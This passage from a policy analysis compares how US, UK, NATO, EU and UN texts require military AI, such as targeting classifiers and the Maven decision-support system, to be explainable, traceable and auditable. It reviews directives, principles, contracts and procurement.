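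The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to an operator or help prioritise them, provided the operator decides what to engage. The display rules and the explainability clause therefore apply to a classifier that runs on an armed drone and suggests targets for that drone's missile. The directive does not cover an unarmed drone that runs the same classifier and passes its labels to an artillery unit, even though the label may lead to the same strike.

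As a result, the explainability clause covers the weapons for which an explanation at the moment of attack is least useful, and omits most of the advisory software for which it could be more useful. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring much more targeting software under the directive. It would also require someone to define where one weapon system ends when the software connects many sensors to many weapons.

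### The "traceable" principle and the documents that followed it

The Defense Department's AI ethical principles, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in a memorandum of 21 February 2020, apply to all of its AI, including decision-support software. Under these principles, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" comes closest to explainability. It means that the department must develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation. This includes transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation.

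The principle's text is mainly about understanding, although its name suggests records. An accident investigator could use the design documents and data sources it covers to reconstruct how engineers built the drone's classifier. She would also need logs of what the drone saw, how it scored the vehicle and who approved the strike, which the principle does not mention. The 2023 directive comes closer to covering such logs in its testing rules, which provide for collecting system data after initial operational testing, as the Pentagon's test director requires. The stated purpose is to check that later changes haven't weakened safety features, and a programme could collect enough data for that without storing the image that led to every label.

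Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, followed the principles with a memorandum in May 2021 that set out six tenets for Responsible AI:

- governance: structures and processes for oversight and accountability
- warfighter trust: training, plus a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users
- product and acquisition lifecycle: tools and guidance for managing risk from design onwards
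- requirements validation: putting Responsible AI into the formal requirements for equipment
- a Responsible AI ecosystem: cooperation with industry, universities and allies
- workforce: recruiting and training people who understand AI

Of the Defense Department's responsible AI tenets, requirements validation matters most to procurement, because a demand left out of the requirement may never reach the contract. Warfighter trust is the most relevant to the operator, but a confidence measure would only give her a score such as 0.91, which she already has. The tenets are instructions for organising the department, so no supplier could build a product to them.

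The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of June 2022 turned the tenets into a work plan, with goals, tasks and an office responsible for each. On its own, it was an internal plan that later leaders could drop. The 2023 directive gave it more force by requiring AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with both the ethical principles and the pathway. Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, the officials who review it must verify that there are plans to meet this requirement. Before the weapon is fielded, they must verify that the deployment and use of its AI will meet it. The directive requires no equivalent review for decision-support software outside a weapon.

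Consistency with a principle is difficult to test, so the directive requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for carrying out the principles and the pathway. Such a requirement could be that any classifier used for targeting must store each frame and score for a year, but the directive itself contains no such rule. In August 2025 the department put both officials in one chain of command by moving the AI office under the under secretary.

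The AI office published the Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. Project teams use it to assess a system in stages, from setting foundations to monitoring the system in use. In one stage, they log decisions for traceability. Of all these documents, the toolkit is the most practical help for someone who has to produce records, but because its use is voluntary, it also has the least force.

### The orders of 2026

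Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 set a policy that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, and gave the department 180 days to put that language into contracts for AI services. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

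The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), President Donald Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth then directed the department to designate it a supply-chain risk. The dispute was about what a buyer may do with a model. Signing the "any lawful use" clause does not change how much a supplier must explain about its model to the buyer.

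The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, covers AI for the military and the intelligence agencies. It rescinded the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 and its attached guidance. The new order requires the agencies to ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but it does not use the words "explainable", "traceable" or "transparent".

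The memorandum's definitions retain some of the older language in another form. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary, which takes at least some records and a usable display. Steerability is the ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives. Engineers can do this by training a network without being able to read its weights, so the definition does not require seeing inside the model. On the scale of demands, the memorandum calls for monitoring and general AI literacy, with a new training curriculum on what current systems can and cannot do. It also lists the four qualities as research and development priorities, but does not include explainability among them, almost ten years after DARPA called for proposals on explainable AI.

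One provision may still improve record-keeping. The agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system the forces depend on unless the government knows about the change and approves it. The White House presents this as protection against a vendor disabling or degrading the system. Under the same provision, a test engineer would also learn when a supplier retrains the drone's classifier.

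The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS described this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, but the Pentagon already had rules on how often it must reissue directives, which the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* cited in 2023. In August the official list, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version. No replacement appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text, including its explainability clause, seems to remain in force. The memorandum also requires agencies to bring all their relevant policies into line with it, which could affect the Responsible AI documents.

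The organisation that buys drones is also changing. On 30 September, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone work under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Project Agincourt, the team setting it up, aims for initial operations by 1 October 2027. The team planned to discuss acquisition powers for the command with Congress by the end of 2026. If Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the team's memo.

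Those powers would create a gap in the directive. Under the 2023 text, the military departments, the defence agencies and one combatant command, Special Operations Command, have duties to design, test and train, while the other combatant commanders are treated as users of weapons. The general policy, including its explainability clause, would apply to the new command as it does to the rest of the department, but the detailed list of a developer's duties would not mention it.

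### The argument over speed

Supporters of faster adoption believe that delay leads to deaths and lost advantage. According to the White House memorandum, "Previous administrations imposed undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" while competitors fielded autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". Hegseth took the same line in November in the counter-drone memo that Vincent described, writing that protection "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions". He told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone defences as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to a task force. Completed legal reviews still go to the department's lawyers.

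The June memorandum calls for speed but also requires testing and keeps commanders accountable. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House likewise promises "responsible use" alongside rapid adoption. Outside the administration, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the memorandum as a modernisation of defence and intelligence institutions in a statement (Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*).

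A week after Trump signed the June memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that a hurried revision of the directive could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a single incident might lead an ally to withdraw basing or overflight rights (Gallego, 2026). He added that an adversary could provoke such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze these risks, and he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by recommendations from decision-support systems, which the current directive mostly leaves out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the order only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned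 that AI may propose targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The argument for speed is strongest where paperwork causes the delay, while Gallego's is strongest where the delay comes from testing, which the memorandum retains. Neither side says much about explainability. The clause in Directive 3000.09 demands so little that it can't be delaying many weapons, and deleting it would save little time. It could be removed in the next revision with little opposition, and test engineers would then lose their clearest grounds for auditing a supplier's data.

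Congress could make parts of the policy harder to revise. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, provisions in the Senate's annual defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, and require the department to report incidents and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. The bill refers to human judgment but does not specify what that would involve. Incident reports are records on the scale of demands, and a statute would protect them from a change of defence secretary, which the 2020 principles and the directive cannot do. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include robust guardrails in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

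## What does the UK Ministry of Defence require?

The UK Ministry of Defence asks for more explanation than the Pentagon does, and its policy covers the decision-support software that Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves out. JSP 936, the ministry's detailed policy on AI, has a clause on explaining a model's outputs, but it is only a recommendation. The compulsory clauses mainly concern testing, information about each model, and working out who needs to understand what.

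### The principle of understanding

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets five ethical principles for military AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. They apply to everything from office software to weapons. The ministry developed them with a government advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and consulted more than 100 experts over 18 months.

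Under the third principle, "AI-enabled systems, and their outputs, must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and designers must build in ways to make this possible. The Pentagon's similar "traceable" principle concerns understanding of the technology, its development and its operation. The UK principle also covers outputs, such as the label "tank" on a drone operator's screen.

The text under the principle partly qualifies this. The ministry accepts that some machine-learning systems are "difficult to fully explain", and requires instead that it can audit "either the systems or their outputs" well enough to satisfy the people who are formally accountable. For the drone, a team could audit the outputs by checking a few thousand labels against what was on the road. That would show how often the classifier is wrong, but not why it gave any particular label. In the next sentence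 of the text, the ministry says that mechanisms "to interpret and understand our systems" must be part of the design, so auditing only the outputs would arguably still fall short.

For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean live supervision or setting the system's limits in advance. The ministry gives the example of a ship that has to shoot down hypersonic weapons faster than a person could react. The crew would have no time to use an explanation before the ship fired, so their understanding would have to come from earlier training and tests.

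### The Lords committee and the government's reply

A House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 examining AI in weapon systems. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023) by Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that gave evidence. The committee's report of 1 December 2023 found that the government's aspiration to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" had "not lived up to reality". The UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI* says those words had to be "translated into practical implementation".

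The committee warned that the training data and processes of third-party models may not be open to inspection. It wanted operators to understand how an autonomous weapon works and what its limits are well enough to override it when necessary. It also called for test standards that covered "appropriate transparency" and for regular independent audits of AI after deployment. The ministry claimed that transparency and challenge were central to its approach, but the committee wrote that "we have not found this yet to be the case".

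The government replied in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (February 2024). It agreed about training, but said that an operator is unlikely to need as much technical knowledge as a software engineer. It promised only to review its existing test standards and update them where necessary. It said its teams would "examine options" for making suppliers disclose the model, the data and details of the model's training, but did not commit to requiring this. It accepted that it had "more to do" on transparency and said it would publish the minutes of its AI ethics panel.

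The committee asked the government to define autonomous weapon systems. The government refused because campaigners and other states might use an official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning some of them. JSP 936, which the ministry published nine months later, describes autonomous systems in general but does not define autonomous weapons. The lack of a definition matters less for explainability than it would in the United States, because the UK's rules on understanding a system apply whatever its level of autonomy.

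When the committee asked how the ministry would put its principles into practice, the main answer was that JSP 936 would appear "shortly". The ministry had issued it internally by May 2024, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). It published Part 1 that November.

### What staff must do and what they should do

Part 1 of Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's policy *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to all ministry staff, including researchers, buyers, test units and end users. It covers recognition software for surveillance, learning algorithms in autonomous systems, decision-support tools and language models used in personnel work, so the drone's classifier is covered whether or not the drone carries a warhead. The policy excludes public search engines, predictive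 text on phones, and common office tools where the risk is low.

In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory action and "should" marks recommended good practice, which staff apply as far as possible in the circumstances. A project that cannot comply with a compulsory requirement may tailor it, provided the team assesses and manages the added risk.

Paragraphs 59 to 65 deal with understanding, which the ministry says comes from "a combination of transparency and explainability". In paragraph 60, it concedes that designers and operators may know well how engineers train a network and how its weights produce answers, yet still find it "difficult or impossible" to explain an individual decision in human terms. The ministry concludes that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems", and that testing is therefore critical. UK policy thus accepts good test results in place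 of an explanation in principle, though whether they are an adequate substitute is a separate question.

The word "impossible" is too strong for some systems. The game-playing agent at Oregon State University could show exactly how its predicted rewards added up to a choice. The word is fairer for an ordinary image classifier, where a heat map can show which pixels mattered without showing why.

Paragraph 61 is the most useful of the seven for someone writing a requirement. Teams must identify each group of people who deal with the system or its development, and work out how much each group needs to understand to act responsibly. The drone's project team would have to consider the operator, the commander and the test engineer separately, and perhaps also civilians and allied forces, whom the directive lists as possible stakeholders. The US directive instead uses the single phrase "relevant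 personnel". Paragraphs 62 and 63 recommend explanations suited to each group and mechanisms that help the groups understand the system throughout its life.

Paragraph 64 gives suppliers some room to withhold information. Teams must take security, privacy and intellectual property into account when they provide insight into a system. If the drone's maker had good reason to keep its training images secret, the team should find another way for people to understand the classifier, such as letting test engineers run their own images through it.

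Paragraph 167, among the rules on model development, covers individual outputs. All models "should be designed for context appropriate interpretability", which the ministry takes to mean that they should be transparent, explain their output appropriately, and give measures of uncertainty that stakeholders can understand. Different people may need different information. The drone's operator, for example, might see the turret highlighted beside the label and a confidence score checked against real results, while the test engineer might see a fuller breakdown.

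The ministry uses "interpretability" broadly here. A supplier could meet the wording with either a model that people can read or an opaque one with a post hoc explanation method. The clause doesn't require a test of whether an explanation is true to the model, so a heat map could pass even if it highlighted the turret while the network relied on the mud. Because the explanation clause uses "should", it is recommended but not compulsory.

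| Paragraph | What the project team does | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | Identifies the groups involved and works out what each needs to understand | Must |
| 75 | Defines the operating conditions and tells operators and risk owners what they are | Must |
| 144 | Shows that the training method and data meet the intent of requirements that it cannot trace into the model | Must |
| 165 | Supplies information with each model so that others can judge the risk of using it | Must |
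| 170 | Tests the system across its operational design domain, including realistic edge cases | Must |
| 62 | Gives each group explanations that suit its needs | Should |
| 63 | Provides mechanisms for understanding the system throughout its life | Should |
| 123 | Designs displays that let users understand the system's behaviour | Should |
| 167 | Builds models that explain their outputs and give measures of uncertainty | Should |

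Of the demands set out earlier, general understanding is largely compulsory, while a clear display and reasons for individual outputs are recommended. Record-keeping is partly compulsory. Teams must document where training data came from and keep it under version control, but no paragraph expressly requires a system to store each image, score and operator command. An accident investigator would therefore depend on another policy to require those records.

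The table also shows that JSP 936 fits awkwardly with the 2022 principle, which says that mechanisms for understanding *must* be part of the design. JSP 936 reprints that principle word for word and makes it compulsory to apply the principles, yet paragraph 63 says only that such mechanisms *should* exist. This most likely means that a team must achieve understanding but may choose how. A project manager short of time and money could take "should" as permission to do less.

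### Requirements that disappear in training

Safety engineers who work on ordinary software expect to trace each requirement in both directions. A system-level requirement such as "detect tanks in daylight" leads to high-level software requirements, then to low-level ones that describe how the code will meet them, and finally to the code and its tests. Engineers can also trace any line of code back to the requirement behind it.

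A learned classifier breaks this chain. Its developers never write low-level requirements for recognising a tank, because training sets the weights that perform this task. According to paragraph 139, traceability "is often lost" at this stage, which makes it difficult to ensure that the software meets the requirements passed down to it.

Where a team cannot break a requirement down, the ministry says it must show that the training method and data together meet the requirement's intent. The high-level requirements must also describe the operating conditions, including how training and test data are distributed. For the drone, that could mean stating what share of the images show tanks on roads, on snow or half hidden under trees. If nearly all the images showed tanks on churned mud, an engineer checking the data against the requirement would have a good chance of noticing before the classifier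 flew. In a passage on synthetic data, the directive warns that AI can rely on different features of the data from those a person would use.

Good data doesn't restore traceability, since the network could still rely on something nobody thought to check. For high-risk systems, the ministry therefore wants a recorded argument for using AI instead of an existing technology. It also accepts that lost traceability, excessive complexity and unpredictable behaviour will sometimes make a system too hard to assure, in which case, under paragraph 206, "AI must not be adopted". This is the directive's firmest sentence on opaque systems, but it doesn't specify how much of this risk is too much.

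### Who approves a system

Teams must give each use of AI an ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood of harm with its impact. The rating decides who approves the project:

- for minor or moderate risk, the organisation responsible for it, such as the Army
- for major risk, a body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the Investment Approvals Committee
- for severe or critical risk, the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases ministers

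The directive calls for special attention to AI "in kinetic effects", meaning the use of physical force, and to novel and contentious applications. It doesn't specify whether the first category includes an unarmed drone that passes its labels to an artillery unit.

The rating is based on residual risk, the risk that remains if the planned safeguards work as intended. If the drone's team argues that a trained operator will catch the classifier's mistakes, the rating falls, and a less senior official may be able to approve the project. But the operator can only catch mistakes if she can tell a bad label from a good one, and the clauses that would help her do that are only recommendations. An approving official would do well to ask for evidence that she can tell the difference.

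Each major defence organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure its AI projects have suitable checks. Every project team must identify its officer, and teams whose projects are of "medium or high" risk must notify the officer directly. These labels do not match the five levels in the approval table, so the team for a project rated "moderate" or "major" has to work out which label applies.

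Each organisation's board must send the second permanent secretary an annual Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, supported by auditable evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that 17 organisations had senior officers by October 2025, including the three armed services, the equipment-buying agency and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. It describes the officers' role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical", and says they do not develop, test or certify systems. The annual statement can therefore provide assurance about the Army's procedures, but someone else has to establish whether the operator of a given drone understands it.

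### Clauses on suppliers

The ministry must have the same confidence that AI meets the directive whether it buys or builds it. Defence minister Luke Pollard cited this rule when an MP asked about placing transparency, testing and accountability requirements on private AI contracts (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2025). The rule is sensible, but it binds the ministry's staff and applies to suppliers only through their contracts.

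JSP 936 does instruct the staff who write those contracts to make suppliers demonstrate that they are competent to deliver a product reliable enough for its use. If a supplier builds on commercial or open-source software, as most do, the staff must also require a convincing argument that this has not undermined confidence in the result. JSP 936 also requires a record of where all the training and test data came from.

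The provisions on explanation are again recommendations rather than requirements. Contract terms *should* consider access to data, algorithms and models throughout the system's life, and contracting *should* address people's need to understand the AI. A buyer could follow every compulsory clause on suppliers and still sign a contract for the drone that doesn't mention explanation. These provisions don't establish what UK contracts actually require.

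### How far the ministry has got

The cover note to JSP 936 calls the document "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Organisations that could not yet meet the requirements were to understand the risk and plan how they would comply. This makes even the compulsory clauses hard to enforce in the early years, since a plan to comply later may be enough.

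Some of the missing detail belongs in Part 2, the guidance volume. It is supposed to contain the framework for rating ethical risk, which helps determine who approves a project, and more on the duties of the senior officers. A set of guidance cards made with the ministry's science laboratory lists Part 2 as unavailable to the public, although this "may change in the future" (*Supporting Resources*). Another card, in *The UK's AI Principles*, recommends starting with a five-question primer in one of its appendices. Outsiders therefore can't check how a team arrives at the risk rating a weapon needs.

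The senior officers' report of October 2025 says the ministry's work on responsible AI is at "a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training, while a minority were not yet using AI. A shortage of qualified people was the biggest problem in all the officers' statements. They also reported "a pressing need for more consistent contract terms", and the ministry was still turning its general policy into guidance for specific uses. The report summarises the organisations' own statements and gives few figures, so its more positive claims are hard to check. It does not discuss explainability or describe how any project met the principle of understanding.

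The Defence AI Centre, a unit within the ministry, offered more practical help in 2026 when it published its AI Practitioner's Handbook. *AI and Defence*, Whittaker's article for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the handbook's main tools. A model card is a short document that records a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and a system card does the same for the wider system around the model. The handbook also sets out what evidence a team should gather and when to refer a problem upwards. A test engineer could learn from the drone's model card that the developers had never tried the classifier in snow, but the operator could not learn from it why the classifier labelled a particular vehicle a tank. The handbook's section on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when Whittaker wrote the article.

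Outside assessments point to similar gaps. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements in June 2026 and identified eight areas of difficulty, including whether evidence is adequate and how people interact with AI. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they consider JSP 936 a good foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) recommends redesigning contracts to fit how AI works. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) is harsher and raises concerns about secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors. Meanwhile, the pressure to adopt AI has been growing. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the new government had "doubled down"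 on its ambitions by mid-October.

Paragraph 40 requires documents, images and other products made with AI to be clearly labelled as such. In November 2026 a freedom of information request revealed that the ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). The ministry would therefore struggle to say how often its staff follow even this simple rule. The lack of tracking does not prove a breach, because staff could be labelling documents without anyone counting them, and low-risk office tools are outside the directive.

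The ministry also undertook to review JSP 936 at least every two years. A review was due by the end of November 2026, two years after publication. In early December, version 1.1 still appeared to be current, with a "should" in its clause on explaining outputs. The lack of a new version does not mean that the ministry missed its deadline, because a review could have ended without changes.

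## What do NATO and international texts require?

In 2021, NATO included "explainability" in the name of one of its AI principles, which neither the Pentagon nor the UK Ministry of Defence has done. But the principle is looser than the UK's rules, and NATO seems never to have issued the detailed standard it promised for 2023. Beyond NATO, states have agreed only to voluntary texts on explaining military AI.

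### Explainability and traceability

NATO's defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. It contains six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. In the public summary, NATO applies them to all types of AI, so they cover decision-support software as well as weapons.

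NATO's third principle is that AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The means it names include review methods, sources and procedures, and mechanisms for verification, assessment and validation "at either a NATO and/or national level". These are all human activities or records rather than software features, so the drone's maker could probably meet the principle with a good test report and a design file, even if the classifier output no reason for any label.

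NATO's wording resembles the Pentagon's "traceable" principle of 2020, which also lists methods, sources and procedures, and NATO says it drew on its members' existing approaches. But the American text at least mentions "relevant personnel", while NATO's specifies none of the three elements in the template for requirements: who should understand a system, in what situation, and which aspect of it.

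Member states have to decide what NATO's principles require in practice. NATO calls the principles "a baseline for Allies" and leaves national commitments unchanged. Two allies could buy the same drone, one insisting that the display show the classifier's second most likely label and the other accepting a manual, and both could reasonably say they had followed the explainability principle. CSET's *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* argues that aligned policies help allied forces work together, including on legal frameworks and technical measures. An officer who receives a target from another country's classifier would want to know what checks that country had made, and she can't infer them from a baseline this loose.

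The broad wording may have suited NATO's purpose. According to *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026), the alliance had found it hard to establish credibility with private companies and wanted the principles to convey that it was ethical and trustworthy. A statement of values can do that without specifying product requirements for suppliers.

The 2024 revision of NATO's AI strategy added no public detail on explainability. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that NATO released only a summary when leaders met in Washington that July. The summary lists the six principles by name, and its new material is mostly about generative AI and testing. NATO wants allied test facilities to be able to determine whether an application complies with the principles, but a test engineer can't check a drone against "appropriately understandable" until someone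 defines the phrase in measurable terms.

### The missing certification standard

NATO gave that job to its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which defence ministers established in October 2022 with one nominee from each member country. Under its founding document, one of the board's main products is a certification standard for responsible AI. The board started work on the standard on 7 February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of the year. NATO (2023) announced that it would turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably for governability, traceability and reliability. The announcement did not mention explainability, which the third principle pairs with traceability, perhaps because it is easier to certify that records exist than that people understand a system.

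The founding document describes a process standard, which would certify how a team works rather than what its product does. For the drone, it might require the team to record where the training images came from and who reviewed the test results. It probably wouldn't set a minimum accuracy for a heat map.

There is no public sign that the board finished the standard. In May 2024, five months after the deadline, Mimi Nguyen, an adviser at NATO headquarters, presented the board's work at a public event. Her slides, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), still listed creating standards among the board's aims and did not announce a finished one. They also included "still a black box" among the main challenges of AI, because it affects the trust of decision-makers, operators and the public. Two months later, the revised strategy still described standards and assessment templates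 as goals.

The most recent evidence is a timeline on NATO's web page *Innovation and technology* (2026), updated on 30 November 2026. It lists the start of work on the standard in February 2023 but not its completion, although it includes events as minor as the launch of a web portal. An internal or restricted version could exist, but if the board had issued a standard for companies to use, NATO would have had good reason to announce it.

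Even a finished standard would bind few buyers. Under the founding document, the "NATO Enterprise", meaning the alliance's own commands, agencies and staff, will ensure compliance with the standard "once issued". Member states, which buy nearly all of the alliance's weapons, can choose whether to adopt it. Until the standard is issued, the main check is a periodic self-assessment, in which the people running an AI project within NATO judge whether they are following the principles. The document describes no outside check on their answers.

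Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, told Defence and Security that the alliance had to make sure the principles did not remain "nice words on paper". But the board's instructions also require that its products not create "unnecessary barriers" to rapid adoption. The pressure for speed has grown since then. In June 2025, NATO leaders endorsed a plan to bring new technology into service within 24 months, partly by accepting more risk. The plan also provides for NATO "standards of approval" for new products, to which the alliance could add a test of explainability.

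### How NATO bought Maven

NATO's purchase of the Maven Smart System is a good test of the principles because the alliance, as the buyer, could not leave the matter to a member state. Maven is decision-support software from the American company Palantir that combines data from many sources and uses machine learning and language models to help with intelligence, targeting and planning. NATO's communications agency finalised the purchase on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's military operations.

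NATO's 2021 strategy required the system to be appropriately understandable and committed NATO to "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before deploying AI. The agency's announcement, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (NCIA, 2025), says commanders can use AI "safely and securely" but mentions neither the strategy's principles nor an assessment.

NATO's purchase of Maven took six months from stating the requirement to acquiring the system, one of the quickest in the alliance's history. The allies agreed to buy from Palantir without competing bids, according to *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan, 2025). A NATO representative said Maven was already "active and proven" in nine member countries. That is a reason to expect the software to work, but without rival bids NATO could not compare the explainability of different products. NATO did not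 disclose the value of the contract (Defense Daily, *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office*).

An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) called six months "insane by defence standards". He also explained that speed might be worth having because military software typically takes years to buy and certify, and is usually out of date by then.

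Maven reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that it met all of the command's requirements, underwent extensive testing and received full security accreditation for classified networks. Accreditation concerns the protection of information, so it would not show whether an officer could find out why a vehicle had appeared on a list of targets. The report describes tests of automated scripting and the responses of opposing forces in an exercise, but no tests of target recommendations.

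Maven offers some traceability of data. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that Maven complies with two NATO standards on confidentiality labels and how to attach them to data. A speaker at an event covered by AFCEA described cryptographic links between each piece of data and the controls on it, and called Maven a step forward in accountability. These links help NATO control who sees a drone image, but an accident investigator would need a record of how a model interpreted the image, which the links don't provide.

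No assessment of Maven against the principles appears to be public, though one may exist, since NATO's rules provide for self-assessments and much about a targeting system has to stay secret. An assessment from the time of purchase would now cover only part of the product. Task Force Maven, the NATO team responsible for the system, added more than 50 applications during 2025, and the platform also runs models from Meta and the French company Mistral. *Melting the frozen middle* (Forces News, 2026) reports that by 30 November 2026 Maven was available to everyone in Allied Command Operations, with a wider rollout expected. After the purchase, a NATO vice admiral told Janes that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". Although he was talking about the system's potential rather than its inner workings, his remark fits badly with a principle that requires understanding.

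European members face a related problem when they buy American equipment. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) explains that they had assumed AI-enabled weapons from the United States would comply with the shared principles, but that Washington has since "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's strategy. An ally that wants explanations from an American supplier would now do better to require them in its own contract.

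### European Union law and guidance

The EU's AI Act of 2024 could have supplied such clauses. It requires high-risk civilian systems to keep automatic logs and to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But Article 2 excludes AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act's preamble gives two main reasons for the exclusion: defence policy has a special position under the EU treaties, and international law is the more suitable framework for the use of lethal force.

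The word "exclusively" means the Act could still affect military procurement in a limited, indirect way. If a police force bought the drone's classifier, the Act would apply to that use, and the supplier would have to provide logs and instructions if the use counted as high-risk. An army could then ask for the same material, though the Act would not entitle it to any.

For military systems, the European Defence Agency, which helps EU countries cooperate on defence, has produced guidance instead. Its *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a working group's annex of example methods, divides development into ten levels, from a first idea (level 0) to monitoring a system in use (level 9), with a review at the end of each. Engineers could follow its approach to traceability, which gives code, models and datasets version numbers from level 1 onwards because gaps in these records become expensive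 later.

Explainability is first addressed at level 3, where the team builds a prototype. The working group wants interpretability, measures of uncertainty and a role for human experts to become product requirements at this point, so that nobody postpones them until acceptance testing or leaves them out. This is sound advice for a military buyer, because a display that shows the drone's second most likely label costs much less to add to a prototype than to a finished weapon.

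The group's reason for wanting interpretability is less convincing. It calls interpretability "necessary for end-user confidence", but a false explanation can also raise confidence. DARPA's goal of appropriate trust was better.

Another method in the annex comes closer to explaining failures. Engineers first look for conditions that make a situation more dangerous. An expert then proposes a cause, and the team tests it against data and simulations. For the drone, the condition might be dust, and the expert might propose that dust hides the turret and leaves the classifier to rely on the road. If the evidence supports this, the team groups similar scenes and tests a sample of them rather than every possible scene. However, the agency cannot make any country use these methods.

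### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main international negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. A group of government experts has been drafting possible rules in a "rolling text". The draft rules cover only autonomous weapons, so they would not apply to an advisory system like Maven.

The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* centres on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Explainability entered the debate as a condition for that judgement. In a UN transcript, one delegate acknowledged that several countries wanted the words "predictable" and "explainable" in the draft, but warned that they had separate technical meanings. The delegate's main concern was that a weapon be "sufficiently or adequately predictable and explainable to inform the human judgment".

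A weapon can be predictable without being explainable, since thorough trials can show how it will behave even if nobody can explain its individual choices. Other speakers put more weight on predictability. In a second UN transcript, the person presenting a revised draft said it removed the word "adequate" as ambiguous and required a weapon's effects, as well as its operation, to be predictable. In a third, another delegation supported the draft's conditions of "reliability, predictability and traceability" and its provisions on automation bias, but did not mention explainability.

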